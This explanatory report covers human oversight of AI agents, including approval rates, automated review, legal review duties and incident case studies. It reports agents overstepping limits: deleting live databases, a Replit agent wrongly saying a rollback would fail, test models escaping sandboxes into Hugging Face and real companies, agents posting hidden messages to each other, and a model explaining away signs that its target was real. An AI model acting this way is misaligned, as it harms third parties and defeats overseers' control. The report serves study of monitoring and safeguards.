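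### How often a session contains an irreversible call

An agent can easily make hundreds of calls in one session. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the probability of at least one in a 200-call session would be

1 − 0.992^200 ≈ 0.80

The average session would contain 1.6 of them.

But calls aren't independent. An agent that answers customers may send emails all day, while one that edits files in a private folder may never do anything irreversible. Suppose each session has 200 calls, and 8% of calls are irreversible in one session out of ten and none are in the rest. The overall share is still 0.8%, but only about 10% of sessions contain an irreversible call, and those sessions average 16 each. The same 0.8% could also come from fewer than one session in a hundred, or from every session.

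If irreversible calls are concentrated in a few agents, an operator with few reviewers can assign them to those agents. If the calls are spread out, nearly every long session needs an approval gate. Anthropic could not reliably link API calls into sessions, so its sample doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

The 0.8% is also sensitive to small mistakes in classification. If Claude wrongly labelled one in every 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those errors alone would make up more than half of the 0.8%. If it instead missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6%.

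### Why so many tools are irreversible and so few calls

In Waghmare and Sufi's register, 21.5% of tools are classed as irreversible, about 27 times the share of irreversible calls. The shares can differ this much because the register counts each tool once, however often agents use it. Suppose the mail-order company's agent has ten tools, and only "send email" and "issue payment" are irreversible. In 1,000 calls, it might search and read 800 times, edit records 192 times, and use the two irreversible tools eight times. Then 20% of its tools but only 0.8% of its calls would be irreversible.

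The two studies also used different methods. The register normally rates a tool by its broadest effect, while Claude judged each call in context, so it could count deleting a scratch file as reversible even if the tool could delete much more. Nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering, where much of the work is reading and editing files.

The share of irreversible calls could grow as agents move into other work. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tracked 177,436 publicly available agent tools. Tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated usage from downloads, so the figures don't show how often agents called the tools. Most of the changes these tools make are of middling importance, such as edits to files. The increase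 came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These general-purpose tools are particularly hard to rate in advance, because the same mouse click can open a menu or confirm a payment.

### Do experienced users monitor more or check less?

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval, never stopping for permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. Counting a turn as the agent's work from a user's message until it stops, users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%.

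Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which moves them from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The company concluded that rules should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, and shouldn't require them to approve every action.

Another interpretation is that experienced users check less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even they let more than 90% of steps run without intervening. The increase in interruptions may also come partly from the switch to auto-approval. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, but someone who auto-approves can only interrupt, so interruptions could rise while the total number of interventions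 falls.

Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections; in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

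The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users might have preferred auto-approval from their first week, in which case the curve partly reflects differences between users, not only changes in their behavior over time.

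*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing the same reviewers over time. It studied 400 people who made 11,429 reviews of code changes that agents proposed to public software projects. The reviewers approved the change in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review among their earliest to 0.79 among their latest. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

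Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved. If it had, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The drop in comments is also weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed and would write less as they approved more. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which is more likely due to a growing backlog than to slower reading.

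Independent logs suggest that users do much of their checking after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs, with data up to September 2026. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in about 46% they pushed back afterwards by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. This is a lot of scrutiny, but an AI model did the counting, and the developers were early adopters who may not be typical. Checking afterwards suits unreleased code, but it is too late once an agent has sent an email or leaked data.

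Interrupting an agent in time may be difficult. The median Claude Code turn in these logs lasted about 20 seconds, and an agent can delete a table in much less. Other turns are too long for anyone to watch closely. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

An agent can also limit damage by stopping to ask the user. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The studies covered different users and periods, which may explain the discrepancy. Neither study shows whether the agent asked at the right moments.

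Over eight months of the shared logs, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote virtually all the code that users kept rose from under 20% to over 50%, while the rate of interruptions stayed about the same. Agents were doing more of the work without a matching increase in live supervision. To tell whether users were monitoring agents or neglecting to, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions users missed, but a log of interruptions records only the harmful actions that someone noticed.

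### What a 97% approval rate shows

In newer figures that Anthropic published in August 2026, users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this is a sign that many users click through without reading.

The rate alone is poor evidence for this. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Automated reviewers, which don't get tired, approve about as many requests as people do:

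| Product | Who decides | What they decide on | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | User | Permission prompts | 3% |
| Claude Code | User | Plans | 39% |
| OpenAI's Codex | Program | Actions outside a restricted area | About 1% |
| Cursor | Program | Actions that simpler rules don't settle | About 4% |

The experiment with 1,053 testers is much better evidence of inattention, because Anthropic knew which requests were dangerous.

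Users may reject plans far more often than permission prompts because plans concern decisions they care about. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. Plans cover the first kind of decision, and permission prompts usually cover the second. For example, a developer can care a lot about which feature Claude builds without caring which command it uses to list files.

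### Actions that never reach a person

The 97% covers only the prompts that users saw. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything the user can. 62% of users had either turned off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

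UpGuard (2026), a security company, found similar habits in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had posted publicly. Of these, 22.2% let the agent delete files without asking, and 19.7% let it send code changes to a shared repository without asking. Only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding an action. Developers normally keep these files private, so those who publish them may be less careful than most. But a permission that a developer grants for one task stays in the file until they remove it.

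Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still stayed within the limit they had tried to set.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases (28% of all reports), the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script does. The 28% share doesn't show that auto-approval raises the risk. If about a quarter of all sessions ran with auto-approval, as in Claude Code, they would account for a similar share of the damage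 even if auto-approval made no difference.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, avoids most permission prompts by working in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read and change certain files without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this worked inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review. An automated reviewer checked the other 720, allowed 713 and blocked seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the blocks and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

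With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. Even those would have covered only 7% of the agent's actions, so much of the safety depends on what the sandbox permits. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make requests that look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

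Cursor, another coding tool, has also made automated review the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user even once. Anthropic is making the same change. The curves from its February study come from a period when Claude Code still asked for approval by default, so they may not predict how people supervise an agent that rarely asks.

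### Harm under manual and automated review

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those under automated review. Serious harm meant a severity of at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested. This seems to favour automated review, but the comparison doesn't show that automated review caused the difference.

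The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they can differ even if the two modes are equally safe. Suppose Claude Code runs 10,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each group do serious harm. The safety systems flag all the harmful sessions and some harmless ones, for a total of 95 sessions under manual approval and 250 under automated review. The harmful share of flagged sessions is then 6/95, or 6.3%, under manual approval and 6/250, or 2.4%, under automated review. More sessions could be flagged under automated review if those sessions run longer and give the safety systems more to flag.

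The grading could also favour automated review. An AI model judged both how severe the harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. If the model inferred consent that the user had not given, as Claude Code's reviewer sometimes did, it would leave harmful sessions out of the count.

Users chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may have kept manual approval because the work was dangerous, while someone building a prototype may have turned on automated review. Manual approval would then look worse even if it prevented more harm. To separate the effect of the mode from the effect of the work, Anthropic would have to assign modes at random and count harm in all sessions, including those its safety systems didn't flag.

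The comparison also has no figure for sessions with permission checks turned off. Automated review adds a safeguard for users who had turned checks off but replaces one for users who had approved actions manually. The case for making automated review the default therefore depends partly on how many users would otherwise have no review.

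## Incident reports: what could and could not be taken back

A log of interruptions leaves out harmful actions that everyone missed, but some of those come to light later. Since July 2025, companies and the people affected have described several cases in enough detail to compare. In two, a coding agent deleted a company's live data. In the others, models got into other organisations' systems or sent false information to a real website during AI companies' own tests.

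### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing without permission. It deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent then told him a rollback wouldn't work, but it worked when he tried it.

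The freeze was only an instruction that the software did not enforce. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said Replit would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones, so that the same mistake by an agent would affect only a copy. The agent's wrong advice was also a hazard, because a user who trusted it might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

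PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies, came closer to losing everything. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, according to Jer Crane, the company's founder. Botcrawl reports that the agent had run into a credential problem in a test version of the system, searched files unrelated to its task, and found a token that gave it access to PocketOS's account at Railway, the company's infrastructure provider.

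When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. So PocketOS had rules, but the token still allowed the deletion. The list is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation without any record of what caused its behavior.

Railway recovered the data deleted from PocketOS, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware (2026), and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, also reports that both Crane and Railway said the data was back. Early reports had made the loss sound permanent. PocketOS first resumed work from a three-month-old backup with significant gaps, according to globalcommunityweekly's *AI Agent Deletes Startup's Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says*, and the OECD's incident database entry, *AI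 Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss".

The recovery depended on Railway because the backups PocketOS relied on were deleted along with the database. Nobody could undo the 30 hours of disruption to the rental companies. Railway already delayed some deletions by 48 hours, and after the incident it extended the delay to the kind of request the agent had used. The agent's deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to step in, but a company has a good chance of noticing a missing database within two days.

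### OpenAI's models in Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced their usual safeguards and placed them in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. The models got out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

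Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI models that sort through security alerts. The agents were active there from 9 to 13 July, when the security team cut off their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company still didn't know whose agents they were.

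After the Hugging Face incident, staff rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but they couldn't retrieve copied data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier, in late May, when one of its teams noticed that an agent was using the internet without permission and leaving messages for other agents on an internal server. The people who handled a security incident on that server in July didn't know how significant the messages were. They blocked one way in, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and resumed testing. By 8 July, the day OpenAI gives for the completed rebuild, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. The rebuild had restored the server to a clean state, but the same agents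 were still trying to solve the same test.

After Hugging Face cut them off, agents kept working on OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the test runs only after an alert on 19 July. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but an incident is easier to recognise after it has happened, and OpenAI had used lessons from this one to improve a monitor's detection of such behavior. Staff had noticed some of the activity in late May, and OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run. For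 the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Claude models in four sets of outside systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases found in 141,006 test runs. Claude was told to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access. But a setup error had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew.

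- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in PyPI, the public library for the Python programming language. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

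On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth case from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, details that were not in the July report.

The first search had missed the January case. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The discovery is an argument for outside investigation, since even before the investigators started, preparing for them led Anthropic to check records it had overlooked.

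PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour, which stopped further installations but couldn't retrieve the leaked credentials or whatever the model had already read. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its search found the first suspicious transcripts. It could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

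Anthropic acknowledges that cutting the tests off from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. A person or program watching live might also have prevented them. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 reached the internet around its 30th action but didn't publish the package until about its 1,400th. Anyone checking the run in between could have stopped it before any outside system ran the package.

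### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of another Anthropic test. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked the public for information about an unsolved homicide. The model filled in the page's form, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page contained no description of a suspect.

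The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit sending forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). Whoever wrote them may have assumed "destructive" would cover a false witness statement, but they left that judgement to the model.

Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then searched their records and found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

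The same tests could have used copies of web pages or blocked form submissions. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

### The cases compared

| Case | Review before the action | Time until someone noticed | Restored | Not restored | Safeguard most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
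| Replit, July 2025 | An instruction to change nothing | Short; the user noticed | The database | The user's time | Separate test and live databases |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Written safety rules | Within a day | The database, in about three days | 30 hours of disrupted business | A token that can't delete, or delayed deletion |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, July 2026 | None for each action; an isolated test environment | About 4 days for Hugging Face, 10 for OpenAI | Machines and credentials | Secrecy of the copied data | Live monitoring with power to stop the run |
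| Claude in outside systems, from January 2026 | None for each action; a prompt stating there was no internet | At least six months in the slowest case | PyPI removed the package | Secrecy of the data the models read | No internet connection |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Instructions that didn't forbid forms | 72 days for Anthropic, 81 for the police | Nothing to restore, since no detective acted on it | Police time spent on the inquiry | A block on sending forms |

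### Access wider than the task

In every case, the agent could do something its task didn't require. PocketOS's agent had a routine job in a test system, but the token it found could erase live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* also criticizes PocketOS for letting the agent operate on live infrastructure when the company could have confined it to a test environment. The police form needed no credential, only an internet connection and permission to press "submit".

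Written rules were a poor substitute for narrower access. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to leave alone every system that the task didn't name. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three more steps of its own work came after the reminder. Without a reminder it never stopped. An instruction at the start of a job that takes 1,800 actions may therefore have very little effect by the end, whereas a login without delete permission prevents deletions throughout the job.

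Narrow access has limits too. OpenAI had confined its agents, and they broke out through previously unknown security flaws. A restricted login would probably have saved PocketOS's data, but containing a model that is skilled at finding flaws requires restrictions that hold up even when the model searches hard for a way around them.

### Backups within reach

Because PocketOS's backups were stored with the database, a single request from the agent erased both. Such a backup protects against a failed disk or a bad edit, but not against someone with permission to delete the whole store. Lemkin's rollback worked because the agent's deletion hadn't destroyed what Replit needed to perform it.

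An operator in PocketOS's position who skipped review because it had backups would have risked losing three months of bookings. A company can test whether its backups justify less review by practising a full restoration with the agent's credentials disabled.

### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

In July, Anthropic attributed its three incidents mainly to the setup error. The models had been told in the tests that they were in a simulation, and in their written reasoning they treated real companies as part of it. Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and thought the models' mistake was arguably reasonable.

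By September Anthropic had changed its mind, and it now describes the model's behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run one at a time, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the signs, but it explained them away during the task. Anthropic also says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

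Stronger evidence that the target was real had little effect on the model's behavior. Adding this evidence when the model was about to commit to publishing the package raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. Only an unmistakable message that it was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and in 22% of the replays with that message, it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

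Better labelling of tests would help but wouldn't fully solve the problem. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, apparently assuming that the test's designers had included it. OpenAI's agents also had little doubt about where they were. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against reaching its goal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online using internet access that the testers had deliberately given it.

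Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They caught all the incidents except the Mythos 5 one, where the model's reasoning led them to wrongly treat the environment as simulated. Claude Code's automated reviewer, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely. New monitors that block actions live caught this behavior reliably, but Anthropic built and tested them after it knew what to look for.

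### Tasks that an agent cannot finish or abandon

Several of the agents misbehaved after they got stuck. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic's October report on further unintended actions described most of the behavior as persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. In one example, agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after their practice pages failed to load (Cross, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, 2026).

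Giving an agent an accepted way to report that a task is impossible may therefore be a safeguard that is easy to add alongside gates and undo. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification in such cases. Removing impossible tasks from tests would also help, though a test of a model's limits will always include some tasks the model can't do.

### Disclosure goes unnoticed for longer than deletion

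PocketOS found out about the deletion quickly because its software stopped working. If an agent copies a database instead, everything keeps running, and the owner may have no reason to check for a problem. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July learned of the intrusions only from Anthropic, and the police learned of the tip the same way.

People therefore tend to find out last about harm that can't be undone, and the delay gives the data more time to spread before anyone changes a password or warns those affected.

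In several cases, organisations other than the company running the agents limited the damage. Hugging Face cut off the agents six days before OpenAI's alert, PyPI removed the harmful package, and a spam filter stopped the police tip. Railway recovered the data that PocketOS's backups should have protected. A smaller victim than Hugging Face might not have had the defences to cut the agents off.

The companies acted quickly once they knew something was wrong. Anthropic halted its tests the day it found the first suspicious records, and OpenAI began stopping runs on the day of its July alert. Most of the delay came before anyone with the authority to stop the agents understood what was happening.

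### How serious the incidents were

The companies' assessments depend partly on whose losses they count. OpenAI stated that the July events didn't affect its customers' data or its products, which is true but leaves out Hugging Face. It also called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can work around technical controls. Three days after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding details of how the attack happened, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was continuing. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent one the same day.

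In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers the police tip, Anthropic judges that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The Philadelphia police called Anthropic's delay in reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also describes the authorities' criticism of the delay.

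Both sides can be right, because they are judging different things. The tip did little harm only because a filter happened to discard it. If a detective had read it, the police might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or questioned an innocent person who had been on that street. A company that rates incidents by their outcomes will rate a lucky escape as minor. What would have happened without the luck is a better basis for deciding what an agent may do next.

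Anthropic's own revision shows the danger of judging an incident too early. In its July report, Anthropic found it somewhat reassuring that the research model stopped when it realised its target was real. When researchers later replayed the run from several points, the model continued the attack in most replays, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. They took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

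### What the cases cannot show

These reports don't establish how often such incidents happen. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in about 47,000. Four in 481 million transcripts is one in about 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower, even though the four include the first three. A company can't use either rate to judge how risky its own agent is, because the first sample contained only tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the second included huge numbers of transcripts in which it had no opportunity to do harm.

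Reports also leave out the incidents that safeguards prevented. Suppose ten harmful actions become public in a year. Reviewers could have missed half of 20 attempts, or 1% of 1,000. In the second case the reviewers would be much better and the agents far more dangerous, but the list of incidents would be the same. Readers could tell the two cases apart only if companies published the actions they blocked as well as the ones they missed.

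The incidents that become public are also unrepresentative. Lemkin and Crane had an audience, and Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. A small shop that loses a week of orders may never tell anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish, but a company that doesn't search its logs won't find incidents to disclose.

Incident reports probably underrepresent agents that hide what they do more than any others. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal its actions in the four intrusions, but still took months to find some of them in its own complete records. An agent that altered those records, or kept anything suspicious out of its reasoning, would be less likely to appear in an incident report.

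## The record of legal duties to review automated decisions

Companies have less freedom to choose how closely to supervise software that decides who gets a loan, a job or a welfare payment than an agent that edits files. France restricted automated decisions about people in 1978, and European Union rules followed in 1995. Such laws are much older than AI agents, so they provide a longer record of how well people review and correct automated decisions when the law requires it.

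### Decisions made by software alone

The EU's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

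Organisations can still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Human review therefore often comes after the decision. A bank that meets the conditions can refuse applications automatically and have an employee review only the refusals that applicants contest.

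In guidance adopted before the GDPR applied, European data protection authorities said that an organization can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on everything the software recommends. Under the guidance, the employee's review must be more than a token gesture, and the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in the SCHUFA case, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept secret which details it used and how it weighted them. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the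 decisions.

The CJEU disagreed in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that if a score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit, then producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, because it would not have made a decision, and the bank could not have given her a proper one, because it generally doesn't know how the score came about. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains.

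The ruling closes one loophole but doesn't settle how much human judgement is enough. The court treated an earlier step, which involved no human judgement, as the decision, and didn't examine what the bank's employees did with the score. A lender that overrules the score in a third of cases might be outside the rule, but the court didn't set a threshold.

The case also shows how slow this kind of review can be. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, the CJEU ruled in December 2023, and the case still had to go back to the German court.

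The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 to replace its general ban and make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the proposed change to the article's structure. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing article continues to apply.

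### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has more detailed rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include many of the systems used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current text, a provider must build such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

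- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

When a system identifies someone remotely, such as by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, border and asylum authorities are exempt if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

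The "safe state" detail is useful because cutting the power to a machine can be dangerous. The requirement about automation bias is weaker. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't properly address design and context as causes of the bias, and that awareness is hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a company trained its staff, but not whether a reviewer was alert to the bias during a particular review. Awareness may not help much anyway, since urging people to pay attention made no difference in the older vigilance experiments.

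Manheim and Homewood criticise the idea, present in the Act, that human oversight is effective. They say this is an assertion without evidence, and that the law leaves standards bodies to work out what meaningful oversight is. Those standards were late, which was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the dates six days before Article 14 would have started to apply:

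| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same current dates.

Nobody can yet judge Article 14 by its results, and many systems won't have to meet it even after the relevant date. The rules don't apply to a system already on the market by that date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version without meeting Article 14. If the system is intended for public authorities, the provider and the authority have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

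### Appeals under US state law

California's privacy regulator has written rules for businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. A business must generally let people opt out of the automated process unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision.

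California's rules are more explicit than Article 22 about what counts as human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, must review it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. This is close to the definition of a reviewable decision used here, but it doesn't set a minimum time for the review.

Minnesota's privacy law has applied to most businesses it covers since 31 July 2025. It lets people question the result when a company uses automated profiling to make an important decision about them. They can learn the reason, see the data and, if feasible, find out what they could have done to get a different result. If the data was wrong, they can have it corrected and the decision reconsidered. Unlike California's appeal, this right doesn't guarantee that a human will reconsider the decision.

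### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government automates decisions first and leaves people to object afterwards. It began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded the next year. The welfare agency compared the income people had reported every two weeks with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't seem to match, the agency asked the person to explain. If the person didn't reply or couldn't produce old payslips, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

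Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The student's income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would apply that average to every fortnight on benefits, when the student had earned nothing, and generate a demand for repayment.

Before the scheme, officials checked about 20,000 cases a year and could ask employers for details. At its height, the automated system sent about 20,000 letters a week. The agency removed most of the human checking and shifted the burden of proof to people who might have thrown away their payslips years earlier.

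A government lawyer had advised as early as 2014 that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in further cases. The government continued the scheme and didn't appeal, though an appeal would have taken the question to a more public hearing. It stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it also conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

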